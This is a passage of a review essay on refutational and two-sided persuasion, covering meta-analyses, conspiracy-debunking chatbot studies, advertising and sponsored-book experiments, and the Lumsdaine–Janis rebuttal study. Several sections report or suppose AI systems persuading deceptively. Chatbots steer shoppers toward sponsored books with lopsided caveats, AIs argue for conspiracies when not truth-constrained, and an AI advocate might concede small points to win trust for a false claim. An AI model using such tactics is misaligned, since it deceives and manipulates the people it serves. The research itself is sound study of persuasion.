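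The credibility explanation, on which candour wins trust, fits O'Keefe's figures less well. A speaker who admits an objection and doesn't answer it is at least as candid as one who answers it. If candour were enough, nonrefutational messages should also be more persuasive than one-sided ones, but on average they are less persuasive. A defender could reply that the candid speaker gains trust but loses more by conceding the objection, or that the trust may come from competence, since a speaker with a ready answer seems to know the subject. Both replies are possible, but accepting either means giving up the simple idea that listeners reward honesty.

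Jamieson, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion messages and attitude change*, compared credibility and argument strength as explanations for a message's influence. Their speaker was Mark Lynas, an environmental campaigner who had once opposed genetically modified crops but now supported them. Some participants received a one-sided message in which he argued for the crops. Others received a two-sided message in which he either just mentioned his conversion or also explained what had led to it. The conversion messages influenced attitudes through how strong people thought the arguments were, and not through how credible they found Lynas, even though a convert should be an ideal case for the credibility explanation because he has given something up for his new opinion.

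Jamieson and colleagues infer that the messages made people think harder about the issue. Under the elaboration likelihood model, that would also help explain why refutation sometimes fails, because a rebuttal that makes listeners more attentive should help a speaker with a good case and hurt one with a poor case. However, people can rate an argument as strong without thinking much about it, so their inference is plausible but not established.

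Xu and colleagues also found that the refutational correction worked through ratings of the message, in their case of how persuasive it was. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because asking participants whether the arguments were "convincing" is close to asking whether they believed the conclusion, and the two answers correlated at 0.75. The persuasiveness ratings correlated even more closely with ratings of the source's credibility, at 0.85. The researchers did not test whether refutation could have worked through credibility instead, so we can't tell from their result which explanation is right.

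Refutational messages may persuade better than one-sided ones because they contain more arguments. A campaigner who answers two objections has also given two further reasons for her side, and messages with more evidence tend to persuade better. Length alone doesn't explain the advantage, since nonrefutational two-sided messages are also longer than one-sided ones but persuade less well. To rule out an effect of the extra supporting material, an experimenter would have to add arguments of equal quality to the one-sided message until it was as long as the refutational one. If the advantage disappeared, the lesson for an AI advocate would be to give more supporting arguments, with no special need to address the other side.

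Refutational messages may also persuade by reducing anger. Ellwood (2021), in *Study suggests persuasive messaging can help counter vaccine misinformation by mitigating anger*, reports an experiment in which they improved attitudes to vaccines this way. People who feel that a speaker has ignored their worries may be too annoyed to consider the argument, as some of the Army's producers had feared. On its own, this explanation has the same problem as candour, since acknowledging an objection without refuting it should calm people too. It could still account for part of the effect among audiences with strong feelings.

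The psychologists Mengran Xu and Richard Petty studied one such audience, people who see an issue as a matter of right and wrong. These people are usually less open to opposing views than others are, but according to the British Psychological Society's *People on opposite sides*, a two-sided message removed this difference. In another study, on mask-wearing during the Covid-19 pandemic, people who did not support wearing masks outdoors at all times became more open after a two-sided message than after a one-sided one.

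In a follow-up by the same researchers, the two-sided message contained only weak points from the opposing side, for instance that gun ownership is bad because guns make upsetting loud noises. The British Psychological Society reports that this message did no better than a one-sided one. Participants seem to have cared whether the speaker took the other side seriously, not just whether the speaker mentioned it. This fits an explanation based on respect and is hard to reconcile with the idea that a two-sided message automatically signals fairness.

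These studies measured openness, though, and a person can become more willing to consider a view without adopting it. They also identify another condition under which two-sided messages should work better, but O'Keefe and Hoeken's results give reason to wait for many more experiments before relying on it. The finding about weak objections seems the most useful for rival AI advocates. A lone speaker can caricature the other side unnoticed if the audience doesn't know the better arguments, but when a rival is present, the audience will hear those arguments and can compare them with the caricature.

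### Why the figures don't measure the effect of a second speaker

In O'Keefe's basic comparison, both groups hear only the campaigner. To measure the effect of a second speaker, a researcher would have to compare people who heard only the campaigner with people who also heard the taxi drivers.

O'Keefe and Hoeken make a similar distinction when choosing which studies to include. They left out a meta-analysis of experiments that compared a story against no message at all, because those experiments test whether to speak or stay silent. O'Keefe and Hoeken wanted to know which form a message should take when someone is going to speak. Adding an opponent to a debate compares speaking with staying silent from the opponent's point of view, and its effect could be many times larger than 0.08.

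In the nonrefutational experiments, the campaigner herself chose and worded the opposing points that people heard, so that figure isn't a substitute. The average loss of 0.05 indicates how much persuasiveness a campaigner loses by admitting that buses will be slower, not how much she loses when the drivers' leaflet argues that slower buses will cut off elderly residents from the hospital.

The figures also don't show which form is best once an opponent has spoken. The table gives the share of residents who back the lower limit. The first column is based on an r of 0.08, and the other columns are invented.

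| Campaigner's leaflet | No reply from the drivers | Reply, case A | Reply, case B | Reply, case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 46% | 36% | 26% | 40% |
| Refutational | 54% | 44% | 50% | 38% |

In case A, the campaigner loses ten points when the drivers reply, whichever leaflet she used, and the refutational leaflet keeps its eight-point advantage. In case B, the rebuttals protect her, because residents have already seen the drivers' best points answered. In case C, the drivers show that her figure for the bus delay is wrong, and she would have done better not to mention buses. A single-speaker experiment supplies only the first column, which is the same in all three cases. To find out which case is real, an experimenter needs four groups, so that each leaflet is tested with and without a reply.

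Rival AI advocates can each refute the other's arguments. If two equally capable systems each gain eight supporters per hundred by doing so, the gains may cancel, leaving the audience where it would have been without any refutation. Refutation would then affect the result only when one side refutes better than the other. O'Keefe's experiments did not measure the accuracy of audiences' judgments, so they can't show whether that side also has the correct answer.

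## Chatbots that refute a user's own reasons for a conspiracy belief

A campaigner writing a leaflet has to guess which objections her readers hold, but a chatbot can ask people for their reasons and then answer those reasons. The best-known tests of this approach concern conspiracy theories, starting with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024).

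### How a dialogue works

Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible, and then the evidence or events that led them to believe it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed their answers into one sentence, such as "NASA staged the moon landings". Participants rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only people who rated it at least 50.

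The chatbot then received the sentence, the rating and the person's own reasons, with instructions to persuade the person that the theory was unsupported. If someone had written that the American flag seemed to wave on the airless Moon, the chatbot could reply that a horizontal rod held the flag out. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, the person rated the same sentence again. A control group talked with the chatbot about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs, and participants in both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

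The chatbot's replies are refutational messages, but the listener has supplied the opposing arguments.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was only about 6 points. Two months later, participants in the first experiment showed no sign of returning to their old beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems lost most of their effect on policy ratings within five to ten months, which is longer than the conspiracy researchers followed their participants.

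These are the figures as first published. In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the article. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had reported that they applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public data. The corrected version of Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, posted in September 2026, covers 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20 per cent. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore appears to hold, though some details have changed.

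### Removing one component at a time

The dialogues may work because of the evidence they present, but people may also defer to an AI they consider neutral, respond to a patient and friendly conversation, or give in to the length of the replies. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two further experiments to separate these explanations. The first randomly assigned 1,290 American conspiracy believers to eight versions of the dialogue, all using GPT-4. The baseline version closely repeated the 2024 procedure, and each of the others changed one thing.

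| Version | What changed | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 |
| No Facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI had instructions to inform, not to persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI had to keep its replies as short as possible | 137 | 13.8 |
| Overt | People learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
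| Adversarial | The introduction called the exchange a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated sentence left out the person's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | People rated their belief before setting out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |

The last two versions test whether the way belief was measured produced the effect. Someone rating a sentence that mentions the waving flag might lower the rating just to concede the point about the flag, while still believing that NASA faked the landings. Writing out one's evidence might also reveal gaps in it before the chatbot replies. Neither possibility seems to explain the effect.

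Only the No Facts version clearly did worse, by an estimated 7.2 points after adjusting for people's initial beliefs (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 11.4). In this version, the chatbot still told people that the theory was false, but then used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. Its first message usually asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

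The result shows that friendly contradiction achieves little by itself. The No Facts instructions banned evidence, reasoning and alternative explanations, so it's unclear from this result which of the three matters most.

The other comparisons are less precise than they appear in the table. Each could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the baseline effect. In the Overt version, for example, the estimated loss was 1.8 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5. Telling people about the AI's aim may have made no difference, or it may have reduced the effect by up to about half.

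The disclosure was also mild. An added sentence told people that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was not true, but the introduction still asked them to remember that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". The debate version kept this assurance. People have much more reason to be suspicious when they know that an AI advocate has been assigned to one side regardless of the evidence. The result also does not establish how warnings work in political conversations, which researchers have tested separately.

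Shortening the replies did not detectably weaken their effect. The Concise version halved the number of words and cut the factual claims from about 26 per conversation to 18. This is a little surprising because Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion closely followed the number of claims, although their limit on the AI removed about two thirds of the claims and this one removed only a third. Costello and colleagues suggest that having the right counterevidence may matter more than having a lot of it, in which case one fact that answers a person's own reason could persuade as much as several that don't.

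In the second experiment, 903 believers had the full dialogue with GPT-5.2, read one tailored message from it, or talked with it about an unrelated topic. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated conversation. The single message had an estimated 79 per cent of the full dialogue's effect (interval 58 to 101 per cent). The back-and-forth may therefore help somewhat, but most of the persuasion doesn't depend on it.

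### Evidence against simple deference to the AI

Presenting a chatbot as a human expert did not significantly change its effect on belief in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. If people change their minds because they regard an AI as impartial, the expert label should have weakened the effect. The deception only partly worked, since 45 per cent of those told they were talking to an expert later wrote as though their partner was human and 21 per cent suspected an AI. The result was the same when the researchers excluded the people who had noticed.

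Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots reduce these beliefs even though people perceive the chatbots as AI.

Trust still plays some part. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, belief fell by about 2 more points for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. But it still fell by nearly 11 points among people with fairly low trust. This pattern fits better with the view that listeners weigh arguments than with the view that they mainly reward a credible speaker.

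### Tailored refutation and the older research

Earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs usually gave everyone the same material and mostly had small effects. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed experiments in which about half of the interventions were priming tasks, such as exercises meant to make people think analytically. *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) tested more direct methods on 813 Hungarians. Rational counterarguments and ridiculing believers both reduced belief, but asking participants to empathise with the people the theories target had no effect. The No Facts chatbot, which relied heavily on empathy, also had little effect.

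Costello and colleagues contrast the effects in their 2024 experiments, 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, with an average of 0.16 in a meta-analysis of earlier work. Part of this gap comes from how the effect is calculated. Everyone in their sample started in the upper half of the scale, so the initial ratings had a standard deviation of only about 15 points, and dividing by such a small spread makes the effect look larger. Some of the earlier studies also tested randomly selected people instead of believers, and people who hardly believe a theory can't lower their belief much.

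These studies also haven't isolated the benefit of tailoring. In the component study, every version that offered evidence also responded to the person's own reasons. Even the Just-the-Facts chatbot was told to address the user's claims in detail. The researchers tested the personal approach without evidence, but never evidence without the personal approach. They could do so by sending each believer a refutation that the AI had written for someone else who held the same theory for different reasons.

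Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested tailored dialogues with Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. The dialogues reduced confidence in those claims more than a short statement, the same for everyone, that the claims were incorrect. But the statement offered little evidence, so the difference could be due to the evidence in the dialogues rather than the tailoring.

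We still have good reason to expect tailoring to help. If refutation works by removing reasons to disagree, as O'Keefe thinks, a chatbot that first asks for the listener's reasons can address those without introducing new objections. The size of the benefit is unknown, and comparing the chatbots' effects with O'Keefe's average won't reveal it, because most of the chatbot experiments compared refutation with a conversation about something else.

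Rival AI advocates could use this advantage in a private chat, where each can answer the listener's own reasons. The single-message result suggests that one written reply might produce most of the effect. Two advocates addressing a hall would have to choose a few objections to answer, much as the campaigner does.

### Correct answers without lasting skill

Giving up one false belief does not necessarily make people better at recognising the next. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested for this improvement in 67 people who completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake, discussed them with a persuasive chatbot, and judged them again. Then they judged new items without help.

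The chatbot raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points on the items they had discussed with it. On new items, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more fakes. Their accuracy before using the chatbot in each session did not improve either. It was 6.8 points lower by the last session, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

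This does not establish that the chatbot made people worse, because no group did the same tasks without AI, and participants may have been tired or bored by the end of a 40-minute session. The finding that they did not improve is firmer.

The 21-point gain also depended on the chatbot being right. Before the experiment, the researchers removed the six of 55 items it had misclassified. When participants started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81 per cent of conversations. An equally trusted chatbot that argued for wrong answers might lower accuracy just as easily. People who have learned to follow the AI, but not how to check a news item, may have little basis for choosing between two AI advocates that disagree.

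### The missing opponent

The AI in the conspiracy dialogues had an easier task than a rival AI advocate would, because the facts usually supported its case. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 of the AI's claims sampled from the 2024 conversations as true. In about 1 per cent of cases, participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. The chatbot did not reduce belief in these conspiracies, but there were too few cases to conclude much more.

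An AI can also persuade people of false theories if its instructions allow it to lie. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially, with no consistent advantage for the truth, though large changes were more common when the AI argued against the theory. Participants rated the AI as more informative when it promoted the theory. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting theories. One recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies.

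Later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments, which is encouraging for audiences who hear both sides. But these corrections came after the AI had finished arguing, whereas in a contest between rival AI advocates, the one defending the theory could reply to them.

Even in the version the researchers called a debate, only the believer defended the theory. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, but a rival AI advocate could draw on far more material and use it more quickly. It might admit that a rod held up the flag on the moon, then argue that the shadows in the photographs point in different directions. That would give the listener a new reason for the old belief, and the first advocate would need another turn to answer it.

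## Advertisements that admit a drawback

An advocate who concedes the point about the flag and then raises one about the shadows is doing what some advertisers do when they mention a fault in their own product and leave it unanswered. Cornelis (2013), in *Persuasive Effects of Two-Sided Social Marketing Messages*, gives the example of Buckley's Mixture, a Canadian cough syrup whose maker advertised it with the slogan "It tastes awful. And it works." The syrup became one of Canada's leading brands, though we can't tell how much the slogan contributed.

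The slogan is a nonrefutational two-sided message, a form that was less persuasive on average than a one-sided message in O'Keefe's review. In advertising, however, this form seems to be no less persuasive than a one-sided message.

### More credible, but not more persuasive

In a 2006 meta-analysis of experiments on two-sided advertisements, the marketing researcher Martin Eisend found that people considered advertisements that admitted a drawback more credible than ones that didn't. According to Cornelis, Eisend also found a strong effect on how novel the advertisements seemed and how much attention people paid to them. But Kuster and Eisend (2012) note in *Immediate and Delayed Effects of Message Sidedness* that people tend to like a two-sided message less, even though they trust its source more.

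O'Keefe analysed advertisements separately from other messages and looked at credibility as well as persuasion. The table compares each kind of two-sided message with one-sided messages.

| Topic | Kind of two-sided message | Credibility | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Nonrefutational | Higher | No significant difference |
| Advertising | Refutational | No significant difference (few studies) | No significant difference (few studies) |
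| Other topics | Nonrefutational | No significant difference | Lower |
| Other topics | Refutational | Higher | Higher |

The two nonrefutational rows may mean that an unanswered drawback always loses a speaker some support, and that advertisers gain enough credibility to make up for it. Campaigners on other topics would lose the same support without the gain in credibility. This is only a guess, since a difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist, but it would explain how a message can gain trust without gaining buyers.

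Credibility was also only weakly related to persuasion in an experiment on health messages. *The impact of refutation on credibility* reports how 853 Belgian teenagers responded to messages against binge drinking or marijuana. Those who found a message more credible also liked it more (a correlation of 0.52). But the correlation between the message's credibility and their intention to drink or use marijuana was only −0.07, which accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in their intentions. An AI advocate that looks honest may therefore change few minds.

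### Why an admission can raise trust

The usual explanation comes from attribution theory, which describes how people decide what caused an event. *When transparency pays off* (Hernandez, Costa Filho and Strano, 2022) illustrates it with someone who praises a car. A listener will probably conclude that the car is good. If the listener then learns that the speaker is trying to sell the car, the praise has a second possible cause and is weaker evidence that the car is good. Psychologists call this the discounting principle. The wish to make a sale doesn't explain why a seller would mention a fault, so listeners are more likely to attribute the admission to honesty and then believe the praise too.

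Suppose 100 people are each selling a car with a faulty radio, and half of them are honest. If 40 per cent of the honest sellers and 10 per cent of the dishonest ones mention the radio, 20 honest and 5 dishonest sellers will admit the fault. A buyer who hears the admission can be 80 per cent confident that the seller is honest, up from 50 per cent.

The admission is informative only because dishonest sellers make it less often. If the law required sellers to mention the radio, all 100 would, and the buyer would be back at 50 per cent. Eisend's meta-analysis fits this explanation. According to *The impact of refutation on credibility*, it found that marketers who disclose a drawback voluntarily are more credible than those who have to, such as cigarette companies printing health warnings.

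The audience's scepticism also matters. In three experiments, Hernandez and colleagues found that two-sided advertisements increased intention to buy by being more credible, but only among people who were sceptical of advertising. Other people trusted one-sided and two-sided advertisements equally. Many consumers are sceptical. In a 2020 survey by the research firm Kantar, only 38 per cent said they trusted advertising as a source of information.

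### A little candour and too much

Even if a seller gains trust by admitting one drawback, each further admission adds less trust, because the buyer already believes the seller. Each new fault still makes the product less attractive.

The car example can show the resulting curve. Suppose the advertised merits are worth 50 points to a buyer who believes them and nothing to one who doesn't, and each fault subtracts 8 points. As before, each admission is four times as likely to come from an honest seller as from a dishonest one.

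| Faults admitted | Chance that the seller is honest | Expected value of the merits | Cost of the faults | Appeal of the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 80% | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| 2 | 94% | 47 | 16 | 31 |
| 3 | 98% | 49 | 24 | 25 |
| 4 | almost 100% | 50 | 32 | 18 |

Here the seller does best by admitting one fault, gains nothing by admitting three and loses by admitting four. The exact turning point depends on the invented numbers.

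The same arithmetic shows why other conditions matter. If the one fault is serious and takes away 20 points, admitting it lowers the car's appeal to 20, and the seller would have done better, at least selfishly, to keep quiet. If the law forces the seller to admit the radio's fault, trust doesn't rise and the appeal falls to 17. If the buyer already knows about the radio, the 8 points are lost whether or not the seller mentions it, so admitting the fault raises the appeal from 17 to 32, a gain of 15 points instead of 7. An AI advocate is in a similar position when its rival is certain to raise a drawback.

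Crowley and Hoyer (1994), in *An Integrative Framework for Understanding Two-Sided Persuasion*, listed such conditions to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. The list covers how much negative information to give, where to place it, how important the flaw should be and whether it should relate to the product's merits. Crowley and Hoyer also drew on optimal arousal theory, which predicts a similar curve for a different reason, that people pay most attention to moderately surprising things. An advertisement that admits one flaw is unusual enough to be interesting, whereas one that admits none is expected and one that admits many may be too strange.

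### Flaws that help without making the seller look honest

A drawback can also improve a product's image directly if it suggests a related merit. A restaurant that admits to having little space may lead people to imagine a cosy atmosphere, and an awful taste may suggest a strong medicine. *When Small Means Comfortable* (2003) tested this explanation against the one based on trust. Two-sided advertisements made the source more credible, and drawbacks with a logical link to a merit led people to think better of that merit, especially when they had enough time to think about the advertisement. But only the inferences from drawback to merit explained the change in attitudes.

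This seems to conflict with Hernandez and colleagues' finding that two-sided advertisements worked through credibility. Both results could be right if the earlier participants mostly trusted advertising, since extra credibility made no difference to such people in the later experiments. The teams also measured different outcomes, attitudes in one case and intentions to buy in the other.

A third possibility is that a trivial flaw makes the merits stand out by contrast. If a review praises a tent for being light, dry and cheap, then complains that its bag is an ugly green, a reader may assume the reviewer had nothing worse to report and feel more strongly that the tent is good.

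The contrast explanation requires the merits to come first, whereas the trust explanation implies that a seller should admit the flaw early, so that people are already inclined to believe the praise when they hear it. Researchers could test the two explanations by moving the same flaw to different places in the same advertisement.

### Why advertisers leave the drawback unanswered

Advertisers usually can't refute a drawback, because it is true and customers will discover it for themselves. Nobody who has tasted Buckley's would believe a claim that it tastes fine. A rebuttal would also make the admission weaker evidence of honesty. If a car seller mentions the faulty radio and then argues that it hardly matters, the admission does less harm to the sale, so a dishonest seller would be more willing to make it.

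An advertiser also chooses which drawback to admit, and picks a minor one that rarely undermines the main claim. A syrup can taste awful and still stop a cough. A campaigner for a speed limit who repeats her opponents' best objection has much less choice, and an objection such as "the limit will be impossible to enforce" undermines the proposal itself. That may be why an unanswered objection does more damage outside advertising.

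The teenagers' responses suggest that refutation isn't always necessary for credibility, even outside advertising. Every message in that experiment mentioned an attraction of drinking or marijuana, and half of the messages then refuted it. When the message used factual arguments against binge drinking, the teenagers rated the source's credibility 5.43 out of 7 with a refutation and 4.83 without one. When the arguments were emotional, the ratings were 5.27 with a refutation and 5.52 without, a difference that could be due to chance. For marijuana, refutation didn't significantly affect the source's credibility with either kind of argument.

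According to *The impact of refutation on credibility*, mentioning an upside of binge drinking looks voluntary because most teenagers regard binge drinking as simply bad, while marijuana is known to have two sides and people expect a speaker to mention both. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask the teenagers whether the admissions seemed voluntary. They also had no one-sided messages for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether mentioning an upside helped.

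### AI sellers that criticise the competition

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what AI sellers do with drawbacks. In the study, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the books each person saw were "sponsored", so about 20 per cent of people would have chosen one by chance. The share was 22.4 per cent when an ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top, and 61.2 per cent when a chatbot had instructions to promote them.

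The chatbots attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones. Of the eleven tactics the researchers coded, this imbalance was the best predictor of whether someone chose a sponsored book, ahead of brief, flat descriptions of the alternatives and appeals to the reader's own tastes. The researchers didn't control which tactics the chatbots used, so we can't be sure that the caveats caused the choices.

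If they did, attribution theory could explain why. Shoppers who don't know which books are sponsored see an assistant warning them off some of the books it displays, as an honest adviser would, and can't tell that the warnings cost the seller nothing. In another version, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled the sponsored books, so attentive shoppers could have noticed which books got the caveats. Even so, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the labels.

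The chatbots' caveats became somewhat more balanced when the researchers told them to hide their aim. The gap between sponsored and other books shrank from 55 points to 38, and the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7 per cent. People were also worse at identifying the sponsored books. But the chatbots changed several tactics at once, and the researchers never told them to admit flaws in the sponsored books. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether an AI seller would gain from admitting a drawback, as Buckley's slogan does.

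An AI's admission of a drawback may also win less trust than a human seller's, because people are used to chatbots that hedge. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (Tannenbaum, 2026) found phrases such as "however" or "it depends" in 57 per cent of 56 AI replies to people deciding what to buy. Tannenbaum works for a company that monitors how brands appear in AI answers, and the study didn't measure whether anyone trusted the replies. A phrase like "it depends" is also not the same as admitting a drawback. Still, if users expect caveats from every AI, they may see them as routine rather than as a sign of honesty.

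Balance seems to affect trust in a chatbot. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with about 80 people in which average trust ratings were 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that supported the user's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. However, the balanced chatbot was not an advocate, so we can't infer from its rating how people would respond to an advocate that made concessions. Two participants trusted the opposing chatbot less because it sometimes changed its opinion, which suggests that an AI advocate making concessions could look inconsistent rather than honest.

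Admitting a product's faults is different from disclosing one's motives. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, which covers 61 papers, found that telling people about sponsorship made them trust the source less and like the brand less. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found, in an experiment on policy views, that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.83 points. Attribution theory can explain the contrast, because a disclosed motive gives people another explanation for the praise, whereas an admitted fault suggests that the motive isn't the whole explanation.

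### AI advisers that have been right before

People can also come to trust an adviser who keeps being right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared how much a good record helps AI and human advisers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mainly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them by text message with "an advisor", which was either GPT-5 or another participant, and could change their answer each time.

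In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer either every time or half the time, and participants learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer and was right in half the cases.

An AI adviser with a perfect record persuaded 90 per cent of people in the fifth conversation, compared with 55 per cent for one with a mixed record. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference which could be due to chance. The contrast between AI and human advisers was statistically significant in a comparison of 263 people.

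Jones and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may think that an AI behaves more consistently than a person, and so treat its past performance as a better guide to its future performance. Or human advisers may get little credit for being right because they explain themselves badly. Even when arguing for the correct answer, humans said something false in 35 per cent of conversations, while the AI did so in about 5 per cent. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Participants thought that AI and human advisers with perfect records had been wrong about equally often, but the record made only the AI seem more reliable.

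It is less clear how much trust the AI gained by being right and how much it lost by being wrong. In the first conversation it persuaded 83 per cent of those who disagreed with it, and the rise to 90 per cent after a perfect record was not significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting AI and mostly lose trust when it makes mistakes. But the 83 per cent was too high a starting figure, because the AI had argued for the correct answer more often in the first conversations than in the last one. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned in advance, the starting figure was 74 per cent. A perfect record raised that by 16 points and a mixed record lowered it by 19, so gains and losses were about equally important.

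### Conceding small points to win a large false one

An AI advocate could try to exploit this by honestly conceding several small points, then using the trust this earns to argue for something false. Two of the other experiments by Jones and colleagues come close to testing this, and suggest that trust earned on true claims can carry over to a false one.

In one of them, the AI's final argument was against a correct answer that participants were, on average, 95 per cent sure of. If the AI had been right in the first four conversations, and participants had seen the correct answers, it talked 67 per cent of them out of that answer. If it had been wrong all four times, it persuaded 21 per cent. In another experiment, participants were unsure about the final question. An AI with a perfect record persuaded 96 per cent of people when it argued for a false answer, though that group had only 24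 people.

However, the AI earned this trust because it had been right about other questions and the researchers had confirmed it. Without that confirmation, its record made no significant difference. It talked 38 per cent of people out of the truth after four correct answers and 48 per cent after four wrong ones. Neither experiment tested whether a concession works when nobody can check it, but it might, since people may take a speaker's willingness to weaken its own case as a sign of honesty.

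The transcripts offer only indirect evidence about concessions. The AI acknowledged the other person's view, with remarks like "I get why you'd think that, but...", more often when it was arguing for a false answer. It was less successful when it made such remarks, perhaps because it made them to people who were already resisting. This association disappeared once the researchers controlled for other tactics. When the AI gave up its assigned answer altogether, which is very different from conceding a side issue to win the main argument, it persuaded 8 per cent of those who had disagreed with it, compared with 71 per cent otherwise.

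A direct test would assign an AI advocate either a true or a false answer to defend, and vary whether it concedes a minor point. If the concession helped both answers equally, it would be persuasive but wouldn't help audiences tell who is right. If it helped the false answer more, it would make audiences less accurate.

The car example suggests that admitting a drawback should become less persuasive as people learn about the trick. Once dishonest sellers mention the radio as often as honest ones, buyers can't use the admission to tell them apart. Developers can instruct an AI advocate to make concessions whichever side it is on, so a well-informed audience should not take them as evidence of honesty. But some shoppers chose sponsored books despite the labels, which suggests that audiences may be slow to realize this.

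A rival AI advocate can help the audience judge a concession by pointing out that the conceded point was trivial or that nobody had disputed it. If the concession does matter, the rival can use it as evidence for its own side, so an advocate has good reason to concede only points that do little damage to its case.

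## Lumsdaine and Janis: how a first message fares once an opponent replies

Mentioning the other side's arguments may do a speaker little good until an opponent raises them. Arthur Lumsdaine, one of the psychologists behind the Army broadcasts, and Irving Janis tested this in an experiment published in 1953. They again compared a one-sided programme with a two-sided one, but had half of the audience hear an opposing speaker a week later. The advice to use a two-sided message whenever an opponent will follow is based largely on their results.

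### Two programmes about the Soviet bomb

Lumsdaine and Janis asked students how soon the Soviet Union would be producing large numbers of atomic bombs. Even experts disagreed widely about Soviet progress. Time's *Science* reports that the Nobel laureate Irving Langmuir thought the Russians might have a bomb in three years, while General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, told a Senate committee that they would need 20 to 60 years.

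Severin and Tankard (1979) describe the experiment in *Communication Theories*. The students first gave their estimates in a questionnaire. Several weeks later, they heard one of two recorded radio programmes, both arguing that the Soviet Union could not produce bombs in quantity for at least five years. The one-sided programme said that the Russians lacked some crucial secrets, that their spies were ineffective and that the country was short of industry. The two-sided programme added that Russia had uranium mines in Siberia and many top scientists, and that its industry had grown since the war.

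A week later, half of each group heard a different speaker argue that Russia had probably developed the bomb already. All the students then answered the original question again.

| First programme | No reply | Reply a week later | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 64% | 2% | −62 |
| Two-sided | 69% | 61% | −8 |

Each percentage is the share of students who moved towards the first speaker's position between the first and last questionnaires, minus the share who moved away from it.

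Without a reply, the two programmes did about equally well, as in the Army experiment. The reply wiped out almost all of the one-sided programme's net effect but hardly reduced the two-sided programme's. An experimenter who tested only the unopposed programmes would have concluded that the choice between them made little difference.

### How much the percentages can show

Severin and Tankard don't report how many students were in each group, so we can't calculate a margin of error. But even with only 25 in each, chance alone would rarely produce a gap as wide as the 59 points found after the reply, however much individual students varied. About 40 in each would be enough to show that the reply weakened one programme's effect more than the other's. These calculations treat the students as independent, so the evidence is weaker if whole classes heard the recordings together, as often happens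 in school experiments.

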